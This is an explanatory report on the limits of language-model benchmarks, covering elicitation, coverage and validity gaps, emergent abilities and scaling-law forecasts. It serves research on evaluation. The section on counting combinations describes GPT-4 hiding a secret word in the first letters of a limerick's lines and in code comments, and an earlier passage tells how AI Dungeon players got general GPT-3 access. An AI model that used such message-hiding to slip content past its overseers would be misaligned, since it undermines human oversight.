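# Why benchmarks give a limited picture of what large language models can do, and what is discovered after release

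## What does a benchmark score measure, and what is a capability?

A large language model, such as GPT-4, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Developers build one by training it on very large amounts of writing. Researchers compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed rule for scoring the answers, such as 200 questions on contract law with an answer key. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts 283 benchmarks into tests of general abilities such as language and reasoning, tests of particular fields such as law or chemistry, and tests for special concerns such as safety.

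Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers, journalists and governments read the scores as a summary of what the model can do. The summary is incomplete because a benchmark covers only a finite number of the unlimited tasks people could give a model, which accepts any text. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft US government guide to benchmark testing, recommends benchmarks when time and expertise are limited but states that they cannot serve every purpose. Since GPT-4 came out in 2023, users have kept finding abilities and failures in released models that no benchmark had tested. To judge how much benchmarks miss, we need to be clear about what a score is and what we mean by "capability", a word people use loosely.

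### From a question to a score

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, use the addition of two-digit numbers as their running example. The benchmark item is a pair of numbers, 23 and 34, with a stored correct answer, 57. The tester puts the pair into a template to produce the prompt, the text that goes into the model: "What is 23 + 34?" A small program called a tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model itself is a mathematical function that takes the list of tokens and returns a number for every token in its vocabulary, with higher numbers for likelier continuations. More software turns those numbers into probabilities, picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the function again until the answer is complete. The item scores 1 if the answer is "57" and 0 otherwise.

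Several choices in that chain have nothing to do with arithmetic. If the software picks tokens partly at random, the same prompt can yield 57 on one run and 56 on the next. If the scoring rule requires an exact match, "fifty-seven" scores zero. Exact matching is by far the most common rule. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that 81.3% used it and 40.7% used no other rule. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, because an unstable output, an ambiguous question or a fault in the answer-reading software could have caused it.

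The benchmark score is the average mark over all items. With $n$ items, and a mark $s_i$ for item $i$,

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

and all the marks come from one test setup: one template, one way of picking tokens, one allowance of computing, the same tools or none. A different setup can give the same model a different score on the same questions. Even the number of tries matters. Some testers allow $k$ attempts at each item and count it as solved if any attempt succeeds (they call this pass@k), which is a different quantity from the share of single attempts that succeed.

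### What the margin of error covers

Hardly anyone cares about 200 particular questions for their own sake. The hope is that they stand for many others. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, makes the hope explicit by treating the questions as random draws from an infinite pool. For items marked 0 or 1, the standard error of the score is then

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}$$

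and a 95% margin is 1.96 times that. A model that scores 80% on 200 items has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 200} \approx 0.028$, so the margin is about 5.5 points either way. Its success rate over the whole pool could plausibly be 75% or 85%, and two models three points apart may be equally good. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

The simple formula for the standard error underestimates uncertainty when questions come in groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. A model that misreads a passage can get several questions wrong at once, so those questions provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16% of the benchmark papers they reviewed.

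NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes two kinds of accuracy that a single percentage doesn't separate. Benchmark accuracy is success on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is success across the wider universe of similar questions. The 5.5 points are a margin on generalized accuracy, and "similar" here means tasks of the same kind, asked in the same way. The margin doesn't cover a different kind of task, or the same task with a better prompt. Bean and colleagues give the example of exams that forbid calculators. Examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on such an exam is a poor guide to how it handles large numbers. A thousand more questions from the same exam would shrink the margin without making the score a better guide to that ability.

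Quite different patterns of answers can also produce the same average. NIST describes two tasks on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%: solving word problems about small tables and judging whether an argument was logically valid. On the table problems, the models answered a given question more consistently from run to run, and their accuracy varied more between questions. On the arguments, their answers to the same question were more often a mix of right and wrong. Extra attempts would presumably help more on the arguments.

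### Performance and capability

Besides wording, test setups differ in the kind of model tested and the software around it. Developers train a base model only to continue text, so it may follow a question with more questions. An assistant model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and give answers. A tool is an outside program that the model can call, such as a calculator or a web browser. A scaffold is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes GPT-5, which is a model, from ChatGPT, which is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and other components.

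Performance is what a model did in one particular test setup. Capability is what it can do when someone asks and equips it well, within a stated budget of effort and computing. If $p(c)$ is the model's success rate on some kind of task in setup $c$, and $C_B$ is the set of all setups that cost no more than $B$, then

$$\text{capability}_B = \max_{c \in C_B} p(c)$$

A test in one setup $c_0$ within the budget estimates $p(c_0)$, which cannot exceed the capability and may be well below it. Elicitation means finding better setups through prompts, tools, extra computing or further training.

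This is close to what Harding and Sharadin call the orthodox analysis, which holds that a model is able to do something if it does it reliably under at least some conditions. They take this to be the working idea among machine-learning researchers. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) draws on the same distinction between having a competence and showing it. For example, someone who fails an eye test in a dark room may have excellent eyesight.

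Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. They use it to argue that ability requires reliable success, but it also shows why a definition of capability needs a work budget. With unlimited attempts, and someone to recognise the good one, UNIFORM would eventually produce any proof or program. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) accordingly defines capability by the targets a system can reach within given work budgets, and it separates what the system has stored from the help it gets while working on a target.

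That help can include the answer itself. Harding and Sharadin give the prompt "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" A model that follows this instruction gets the sum right with very little setup, but without doing any addition. Memorised answers have the same effect on a larger scale, and they are a real problem because test questions often end up in training data (researchers call this contamination). Harding and Sharadin cite a finding that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of cause-and-effect pairs. They propose varying the question: the answer should change when 23 becomes 24, but not when "+" is written as "plus". A correct answer that fails either check does not count as addition. They concede that the check works badly for some abilities, such as translation, where almost any change to the input should change the output. The definition above therefore needs two more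 conditions: the items must be new to the model, and the setup must not contain the answer.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* defines capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test conditions, rather than as a maximum. This definition suits a company that wants to know how well a model will usually work for its customers. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) distinguish estimating average performance, which takes a large sample, from finding the best case, which takes enough resources to get past incidental obstacles such as a rate limit or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors). The best case is more useful for considering what may be discovered after release, because very many users try very many setups and share the ones that work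 well. However, Kapoor and colleagues warn that a single success shows that a task is feasible but not how often the model would succeed again.

Nobody can list all the setups over which the maximum is taken. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that evaluators observe only performance and have to infer capability from it. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that a developer's own test result is a lower bound on capability, because it reflects the prompts, scaffold and training budget the developer happened to use, and an outsider with better ones can exceed it.

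Careless elicitation can also overstate a model's capability. Suppose a tester tries twenty equally good prompts, each with a true success rate of 80%, and gives each an independent run of 200 items. The best of the twenty will score around 85% by chance alone. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore tells testers to tune their prompts on one part of the items, typically 70–80%, and to report results only on items they have kept apart. The Network, which nine countries and the European Union formed, warns just as firmly that a prompt badly suited to a model reveals little about what that model could do with a suitable one.

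### Three gaps

An invented example shows ways a benchmark score can fail to reflect a model's capability. A developer tests a new model on a benchmark called Contract Reasoning, which has 200 multiple-choice questions and tells the model to reply with a single letter. The model scores 80%. After release, other people test it on other tasks, using a few hundred cases for each.

| Task and setup | Success rate |
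| --- | --- |
| The 200 benchmark questions, single-letter reply | 80% |
| New questions of the same kind, with room to reason in writing first | 92% |
| Sixty-page contracts: find the clause that will cause trouble | 45% |
| Polish and English versions of one contract: find where they disagree | 90% |

The twelve-point difference between the first and second rows is too large for sampling error to explain. It is an elicitation gap, the difference between performance in a test and what better elicitation would have shown. The Polish contracts reveal a coverage gap, which is a capability that no benchmark in use tests. The 80% score had no bearing on that skill. The sixty-page contracts reveal a validity gap, the difference between what a score measures and what its name suggests. Contract Reasoning measures the ability to choose among answers to short questions in which an examiner has already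 picked out the relevant facts. A law firm that relied on the benchmark's name would expect about 80% on contracts this long and get 45%.

Coverage and elicitation gaps hide ability. A validity gap can hide it too, for example when scoring software rejects correct answers because they are in an unexpected format. But a validity gap can also make a model look better at the named skill than it is, as it does here. So a high score followed by poor results in use is evidence that benchmarks are misleading, but not that the model has hidden ability.

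This report uses the division into three to organise the evidence, but the terminology is not settled. Researchers use several related terms, some of which describe opposite problems. *Frontier Lag* (2026) takes "evals gap" from the safety organisation Apollo Research to describe how models that fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed with better elicitation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "evaluation gap" mainly to describe systems that do well in tests and worse in practice. Psychologists and, more recently, benchmark researchers discuss the validity gap as a matter of construct validity.

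The gaps can also overlap. If the invented benchmark had the broader name Legal Skill, the missing Polish contracts would count against its validity as well as its coverage. The gaps can also change over time, as new benchmarks close coverage gaps and older ones reach saturation, where the best models all score so high that their scores no longer distinguish them.

### Whose surprise, and when

A capability surprise is an ability that becomes known only after release. It may surprise the public but not the developer, because companies run tests they do not publish and use models internally before anyone outside sees them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes how little outsiders know about this testing and use. When users find an ability that the release documents do not mention, they show that the public record was incomplete. Showing that the developer was also surprised takes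 further evidence, such as a statement from the company or a pre-release test that looked for the ability and missed it. Abilities that surprise the developer are the more serious safety concern, because a company cannot design safeguards against an ability it does not know about.

A product can keep its name while the developer retrains the model inside it or connects it to new databases and tools, so an ability that users find in ChatGPT a year after launch may not have existed at launch. The cleanest check is to run the original weights (the numbers set by training) with tools that were available on release day. If the model succeeds, it had the ability at release and nobody had found it. If it succeeds only with a later tool, that tool supplied at least part of the ability. Harding and Sharadin go further and suggest treating a model inside a sufficiently complex scaffold as a new model.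 A newly discovered prompt doesn't count as a later tool, because anyone could have typed it on release day. Outsiders can run this check if the original weights can be downloaded. Otherwise, they depend on the developer to keep the old version available.

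## Why can a fixed test not reveal an ability nobody thought to test?

The 80% score on the invented Contract Reasoning benchmark had no bearing on Polish contracts because none of the 200 questions involved Polish. A longer benchmark could include some Polish. The stronger claim is that any fixed set of tests, however long, can miss abilities, and the argument for it has four steps:

1. A language model accepts any text, so there is no limit to the tasks people can give it.
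2. People write a benchmark's items and scoring rule in advance, with particular abilities in mind.
3. The score depends only on the marks for those items. Two models that answer every item identically get the same score, even if one of them can also do something that the other can't.
4. The score is therefore evidence about an untested ability only to the extent that models which do well on the items also tend to have that ability.

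The first three steps are hard to dispute, so the argument depends on the strength of the link in the last step. If skill at exam questions always came with every other skill, a short exam would be enough. Two papers, from 2022 and 2023, give the main reasons to doubt this.

### Open-ended inputs and outputs

Developers can forecast quite accurately how a model's average error at predicting text will fall as they make the model larger and train it on more data. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, argues that a model's specific abilities are hard to forecast, partly because some appear abruptly as models grow. It also argues that a finished model can have whole areas of competence that neither its developer nor its users know about until somebody happens to type an input that calls on them.

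One example is AI Dungeon, a text adventure game whose developer had further trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, on fantasy role-play. Players discovered that with the right inputs they could get the game to discuss any topic, which gave them general access to GPT-3. Someone testing how well it worked as a game would have had little reason to test its arithmetic.

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 reported that the model got most simple multiplication problems wrong. According to *NN Inner Monologue*, a page on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, AI Dungeon players and other early users found in July 2020 that they could get it to solve such problems by having a fictional character work through them step by step. In the page's simplified explanation, if a problem takes $n$ steps and GPT-3 gets each one right with probability $p$, the whole answer is right with probability $p^n$. Spelling out the steps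 makes each one easier, which raises $p$. For a five-step problem, raising $p$ from 90% to 99% raises the success rate from 59% to 95%.

A LessWrong forum post, *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly*, describes one such early attempt. The writer got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by running two copies of the game, one to return the next number on the list and one to keep the running total. This took some correcting and two repeated attempts, and the model still struggled with large sums. A reader who tried a similar prompt got a muddled reply. The writer was clearly doing part of the work, but several research groups later rediscovered the step-by-step effect independently. OpenAI had tested multiplication, so this was an elicitation gap. Its tests did not include the fictional conversation, and nobody writing an arithmetic test in 2020 had an obvious reason to include one.

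In a more controlled example, Ganguli and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict if a person under arrest would reoffend, a task hardly anyone would think to give it. They believe nobody should use language models for this, and they chose it because the ability would be plainly troubling. Their data covered more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and included each person's risk score from COMPAS, a commercial algorithm, and whether the person reoffended within two years. The prompt, which other researchers had written for an experiment on human volunteers, described a defendant's sex, age, charge and earlier record and asked whether this person would commit another crime. Ganguli and colleagues placed 50 example cases with answers before each question and compared the probabilities that the model gave to "Yes" and "No".

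Larger models were more accurate. The table compares COMPAS with the largest model, which had 52 billion weights, or parameters. A false positive is a person who the system predicted would reoffend but who did not.

| Predictor | Accuracy | False positive rate for Black defendants, as a multiple of the rate for white defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| COMPAS | 66% | 1.92 |
| Largest model, race left out of the prompt | 63% | 1.5 |
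| Largest model, race stated in the prompt | 63% | 2.21 |

Even with race in the prompt, the model had lower false positive rates than COMPAS for both groups, but it spread its errors less evenly between them. Ganguli and colleagues add that such crime data contain measurement errors, and that no algorithm can satisfy every common definition of fairness at once. The model's accuracy of 63% is also poor, and some of its ability came from the 50 solved cases. Still, the experiment shows that a general-purpose model came close to a specialised commercial product at a task its developers hadn't built it for, and that researchers needed only a prompt to discover this. Once they had thought of the task, they could measure the model's performance with an ordinary dataset and a fixed scoring rule.

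Outputs are also open-ended, which makes testing harder even when the input is fixed. Ganguli and colleagues asked a 52-billion-parameter assistant to say something offensive. It instead listed offences by other AI systems, and got the facts about IBM's Watson wrong. A rule that only marks replies as offensive or inoffensive would presumably pass this one and miss the false claims about Watson. The group also published more than three thousand imitation poems from a large model. Exact matching can't measure the quality of a poem. The researchers found some of the poems impressive but could not offer a formal evaluation, and they expect abilities of this kind to be hard to study systematically.

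### Performance and behaviour

*Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer, 2023) describes a hypothetical model called the Newformer, which a company releases with a completely different internal design from the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. It beats every Transformer on the vast majority of benchmarks, and independent laboratories confirm the results, even on new tests. Nobody can afford to train a second copy, and smaller versions don't show the same abilities. From the benchmark results alone, researchers would know that the Newformer is better at things they already wanted from a model. They wouldn't know whether it gets stuck repeating itself, as older models do, or whether it can do anything that nobody has asked of it.

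What is missing, in the paper's terms, is knowledge of the model's behaviour. Holtzman and colleagues define a behaviour as a rule that predicts some feature of the output from the input, such as whether the model will fall into a loop of repeated phrases. If $M$ stands for the model's output and $B$ for the rule's prediction, the rule is informative to the extent of

$$I(M;B) = H(M) - H(M \mid B)$$

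Here $H(M)$ is the entropy of the output, the average number of bits needed to record what the model writes. $H(M \mid B)$ is the average number still needed by someone who already knows the rule's prediction. If a rule cuts the average from 1,000 bits to 990, it accounts for 10 bits. A perfect copy of a model that involves no randomness would predict every word without explaining anything, so Holtzman and colleagues look for rules that are short as well as informative.

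GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is a historical example. People on the internet often write "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) before a short summary of a long text. If a user types those letters after an article, GPT-2 writes a summary. Similarly, it produces a translation when given a French sentence followed by the label "English sentence:". Researchers found these behaviours by looking at what GPT-2 wrote and only afterwards measured them with benchmarks. At the time, the usual way to test such a model on summaries was to train it further on examples of summaries, and the resulting scores would not have revealed the effect of typing "TL;DR". A benchmark could have included that prompt only if its author had already thought of it.

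The "TL;DR" rule also covers more than a summarisation score does, because it predicts what the model will do with articles nobody has tried yet, while the score is only an average over articles already chosen. The score also doesn't show how the model succeeds. A good summary has to reproduce unfamiliar names from the article, so the model must be able to copy, but a tester who looks only at the score can't tell whether it is copying or doing something else.

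Two years later, Holtzman and Tan (2025) went further in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, arguing that nearly every major ability of language models was first discovered by someone trying out prompts. Their cases include learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, and step-by-step reasoning. But they chose famous cases and don't count abilities discovered in other ways, so their evidence doesn't establish "nearly every". They also acknowledge that discovery by trial can mislead. Microsoft researchers exploring an early GPT-4 had reported many striking new abilities, some of which turned out to be narrower than they looked. GPT-4 could decode a shift cipher, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, but had trouble encoding one. It also did much worse when the shift wasn't 1, 3 or 13, the values most common on the internet. Holtzman and Tan therefore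 want exploration first, then formal studies that vary the prompt systematically. A benchmark is useful at that later stage, when researchers have a definite claim to check.

### Counting the combinations

Adding tests for each new behaviour becomes unmanageable, as Holtzman and colleagues explain with another thought experiment. Users of a new model notice that it can hide a secret message in its text while doing some other job. Existing benchmarks are unlikely to test for this. Someone could write a test, but the interesting question is how the new behaviour combines with every existing task. For a suite of 200 tasks, that means 200 new combinations to test. Holtzman and colleagues give examples from GPT-4 that hide the word "pooch", one in the first letters of a limerick's lines and another in the comments of a short computer program. They had to select heavily from GPT-4's attempts to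 get these examples, so the ability was still unreliable in 2023.

The numbers get worse when tasks draw on several skills at once. Suppose a benchmark author lists 100 skills, such as translation, tax law and spotting sarcasm, and wants to test every set of three. The number of sets is

$$\binom{100}{3} = \frac{100 \times 99 \times 98}{3 \times 2 \times 1} = 161{,}700$$

A very large benchmark of 10,000 items, with one item for each set, could cover all 4,950 pairs, but only about 6% of the sets of three and about 0.3% of the 3.9 million sets of four.

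This count assumes that the author can list all the skills, but the abilities that cause surprise may be missing from the list, in which case 6% is too high. It also treats every set of three skills as a separate unknown, which may exaggerate the gap. If a model that is good at translation, tax law and sarcasm can nearly always manage a task that needs all three, then 100 single-skill tests would be enough, and leaving the other 94% of sets untested would do no harm. Many of the sets wouldn't make a sensible task anyway.

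Random sampling also helps. If the author draws the 10,000 sets at random, the average mark estimates the model's success rate over all 161,700 to within about one percentage point, whatever fraction of them the benchmark covers. But a random sample can easily miss rare exceptions. If only five of the sets bring out something remarkable, the chance that the sample includes any of them is about 27%. Even if it includes one, the extra pass raises the average by only a hundredth of a percentage point, so nobody will notice unless they read the answers.

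*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) is a real test along these lines. It uses a list of 101 language skills, such as metaphor and the red herring, and 100 topics, such as sewing and duelling. Each prompt combines $k$ randomly chosen skills with a random topic, and the model must write a few sentences that show all of the skills at once. With $k = 5$ there are about 79 million sets of skills even before the choice of topic, yet a few hundred draws give a reliable average. Most models of the time struggled at $k = 3$, while GPT-4 did reasonably well at $k = 5$. The researchers estimated, based on how rarely the skills and topics appear in ordinary text, that at least a third of GPT-4's correct five-skill answers used a combination that had never occurred in its training data.

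A strong model can therefore use its skills in new combinations, which makes the untested ones somewhat less of a worry. Yu and colleagues also found that some models ranked above Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on a popular leaderboard but were worse at combining skills, so the usual scores were a poor guide to this ability. When models do surprise people on combined tasks, it is often by doing worse than expected. *BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) mentions two studies in which models failed more often than expected when several independent problems were merged into one. For a combination to reveal a hidden ability, it has to work better than its parts. The AI Dungeon players found such a case, since GPT-3 multiplied better inside a piece of fiction than when they asked it directly. Neither Skill-Mix nor the count of combinations shows how common such cases are.

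### Very broad suites and odd scores

BIG-bench, a test suite from 2022, was designed to catch abilities that narrower benchmarks would miss. According to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), its designers thought that existing benchmarks mostly tested things models were already known to do, and so couldn't identify new and unexpected capabilities. They let anybody submit a task and ended up with more than 200. Contributors came from OpenAI, Google and the wider research and software communities, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). This made the suite less dependent on one team's imagination, but someone still had to think of each task. The form of a task also matters, as well as its subject. For example, BIG-bench has multiple-choice questions on film recommendation. Ganguli and colleagues used the same kind of film data but had models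 predict the ratings that a user would give, which allowed a comparison with other prediction methods that the multiple-choice version doesn't. Their largest model did slightly better than a method that always predicts a film's average rating, but worse than specialised software.

Much of this breadth was soon lost, because many researchers switched to BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of 23 tasks. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports that the selection left out tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human results for comparison, or any scoring method other than multiple choice and exact match. The selection also left out every task on which the best model had already beaten the average human rater. These rules are sensible for a compact test on which models can still improve, but they remove open-ended tasks, which are hard to score, and tasks on which models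 had turned out to be unexpectedly strong.

By early 2025 the best models scored above 90% on the 23 tasks, so Kazemi and colleagues, mostly at Google, wrote a harder replacement for each. One of the old tasks asks whether a logical expression such as "(not True) or False" is true. They tried to make it harder with much longer expressions, but the model they were using unexpectedly stayed accurate however long the expressions became. When they looked at how it was working, they found that it had turned the problem into a line of Python code and evaluated the expression directly.

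Holtzman and colleagues accept that an odd pattern of scores, such as very different results on two tests that ought to be similar, can give researchers a clue to an unknown behaviour and where to look for it. The Python case shows that such a clue can be useful, but finding it required benchmark items close enough to the unknown behaviour for the behaviour to affect the scores, and someone who found the scores strange and read the answers. If none of the items calls on an ability, such as hiding messages in limericks, there is no odd score to investigate.

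Holtzman and colleagues still call benchmarks the best way to compare models across laboratories, and expect that to remain true indefinitely. Two laboratories can compare their results because they used the same items and scoring rule, unlike two users who try their own prompts. To find new abilities, Holtzman and colleagues suggest measuring known behaviours directly, combining them with existing tasks and flagging unexpected combinations for a person to inspect. Software could automate much of that work, but it would still need a set of known behaviours to start from. "TL;DR" became one of these known behaviours because people had read what GPT-2 wrote.

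## Could the abilities have been predicted before release?

Developers would like to know about effects such as "TL;DR" before they pay to train a model. They can forecast the training loss very well, but have had much less success forecasting individual abilities.

### Why loss is easier to forecast than a single ability

The loss measures how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a passage, the model gives some probability $p$ to the token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of $-\log p$ over all the tokens. With logarithms to base 2, a model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 2 bits.

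Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers increase computing, data and the number of parameters together. Researchers call such curves scaling laws. The version in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

where $C$ is the computing used in training, $b$ is negative, and $c$ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited computing, because text is never perfectly predictable. A developer trains some small models, fits $a$, $b$ and $c$ to their losses, and reads off the loss of a much larger one. Ganguli and colleagues compare computing, data and parameters to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, in which a shortage of one limits what the others can do.

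A smooth loss curve can hide sudden changes in a particular skill because the loss is an average, and an average can be easier to predict than its parts, just as seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a given day. Suppose that one token in a million is a digit in the answer to a three-digit sum. If a model goes from guessing these digits at random to predicting them correctly, its loss falls by about 3.3 bits on each one ($\log_2 10$), but its average loss falls by only 0.0000033 bits. That drop is too small to notice on the loss curve, even though the model can now add three-digit numbers.

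Ganguli and colleagues collected several such jumps from models of the early 2020s. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion version got 8% and the 175-billion version 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects where guessing earns 25%, versions of DeepMind's Gopher with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, while the full 280-billion model scored 60%. A series of Google models improved very little at writing programs as their size increased a hundredfold, then went from 6% to 13% when it roughly doubled. Current models are far better at all of these tasks. The jumps started a dispute about whether developers can predict new abilities.

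### The dispute over emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that nobody could therefore predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. One of their examples is a test in which the model must judge whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one example, and its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type with 540 billion parameters, later scored above chance.

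Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule creates many of these jumps. The chances of getting each token right multiply, as they did for the steps in GPT-3's multi-step problems, so a model with per-token accuracy $p$ gets a five-token answer entirely right about $p^5$ of the time.

| Accuracy per token | All five right | Average number of wrong tokens |
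| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.1% | 3.75 |
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 80% | 33% | 1 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.25 |

The first column rises steadily, while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. A short test makes the contrast sharper, because a model with a true success rate of 0.1% will most likely get nothing right on 200 questions and appear to lack the ability completely. The formula treats errors on different tokens as independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit is false, but it reproduces the shape of the published curves.

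"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the scoring rule, using GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. When the researchers counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they still marked whole answers right or wrong but used many more questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. In BIG-bench, over 92% of the abilities that Wei listed as emergent appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and a multiple-choice mark of 0 or 1. The researchers also produced sudden "abilities" in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough scoring rule.

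The reply explains much of the addition result. If we treat each sum as having three independent digits, GPT-3's scores of under 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to per-digit accuracies of under 22%, 43% and 93%. Per-digit accuracy still rises steeply, but we can't tell how steeply because GPT-3 had no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

However, a sum with one wrong digit is useless to someone who needs the correct one, so the jump in fully correct answers matters in practice, whatever its cause. A forecaster also can't tell from a smooth underlying quantity when the useful score will rise sharply. Wei and colleagues had seen the loss on correct answers improve in six BIG-bench tasks while the scores stayed flat, but they could not use it to predict the model size at which the scores would rise. Schaeffer and colleagues say they are not claiming that models can't have emergent abilities.

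Multiple-choice results are harder to predict than the 2023 paper suggested. In that paper, the jumps of Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score, which gives partial credit according to the probabilities the model assigns to the options. But Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that the Brier score was not enough to make results predictable. The score also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options, so a forecaster has to predict those too. For example, if a larger model raises its probability for the right answer from 2% to 4%, but raises a tempting wrong answer from 1% to 5%, its mark drops from 1 to 0. On a set of school science questions, the probability of the right answer rose closely with the computing used in training for about 90% of the questions,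 but for only 40% when the researchers measured that probability relative to the other options.

### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI made two kinds of forecast for GPT-4. In one, it accurately predicted the model's final loss on OpenAI's internal code, which was not in the training data. It made the forecast shortly after the training run began, using results from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute and no partial results from the run itself.

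Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI also recorded a forecast of how often it would solve problems from HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions. The forecast was based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing. The method relies on how often the small models solve each problem, so it doesn't work for problems they never solve. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast was very accurate for the third-easiest group and nearly as good for most of the others, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. This is impressive for a thousandfold extrapolation, but a new ability would have been most visible on the problems left out.

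The same report says that some capabilities remain hard to predict. Its example is Hindsight Neglect, a task from a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse. The model has to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models did worse on it as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so anyone extrapolating from those models would have wrongly predicted a decline.

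Outsiders had less information to base predictions on. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions after the release of GPT*, a LessWrong post, reviews its writer's earlier prediction, based on scaling laws, that GPT-4 would score 79.4% on MMLU, above the previous record of 75.2%. GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Loss forecasts have become very precise. *Predictable Scale* (2025) reports an average error of 0.50% on models outside the range used for fitting, compared with 2.68% for the Chinchilla formula, an earlier standard. The open research project Marin registered a forecast for the largest model in its Delphi series before training it. The forecast was within 0.2% of the final loss and used 300 times less computing than the full run, according to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, Marin's description page for a smaller Delphi model.

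Benchmark scores often don't improve predictably with scale. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 (39%). On the rest, scores fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy, or showed no trend. Details of the test could change the pattern. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose and fell with scale in one study but followed a smooth curve in another, which differed in details such as the number of answer options.

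A team at Apple got better results by training its own models in a consistent way. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted accuracy $Q$ directly to training computing $C$:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

This closely resembles OpenAI's formula for pass rates. If each tenfold increase in computing halves the right-hand side, three such increases take a model from 10% accuracy to 32%, then 56%, then 75%. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. But the largest models used at most 6.7 times as much computing as those in the fit, and the team fitted the formula only to runs that already scored at least five points above chance. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of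 Language Models* (2025) found that forecasts on its benchmark were useful only when they included models that used at least about a hundredth of the target's computing.

The newest method deals with small models that score close to zero by giving them help. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, show a model part of a worked solution, either the opening or the whole text with random words blanked out. In a third version, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences each token. With more help, even a weak model gets some answers right, and its accuracy rises smoothly. Extra help acts much like extra computing, so the researchers can fit one curve to both:

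$$\text{accuracy} \approx \sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)$$

Here $C$ is the logarithm of the amount of computing, $H$ is the amount of help, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The full version also has an adjustable floor and ceiling. Setting $H$ to zero gives the forecast for a larger model without help.

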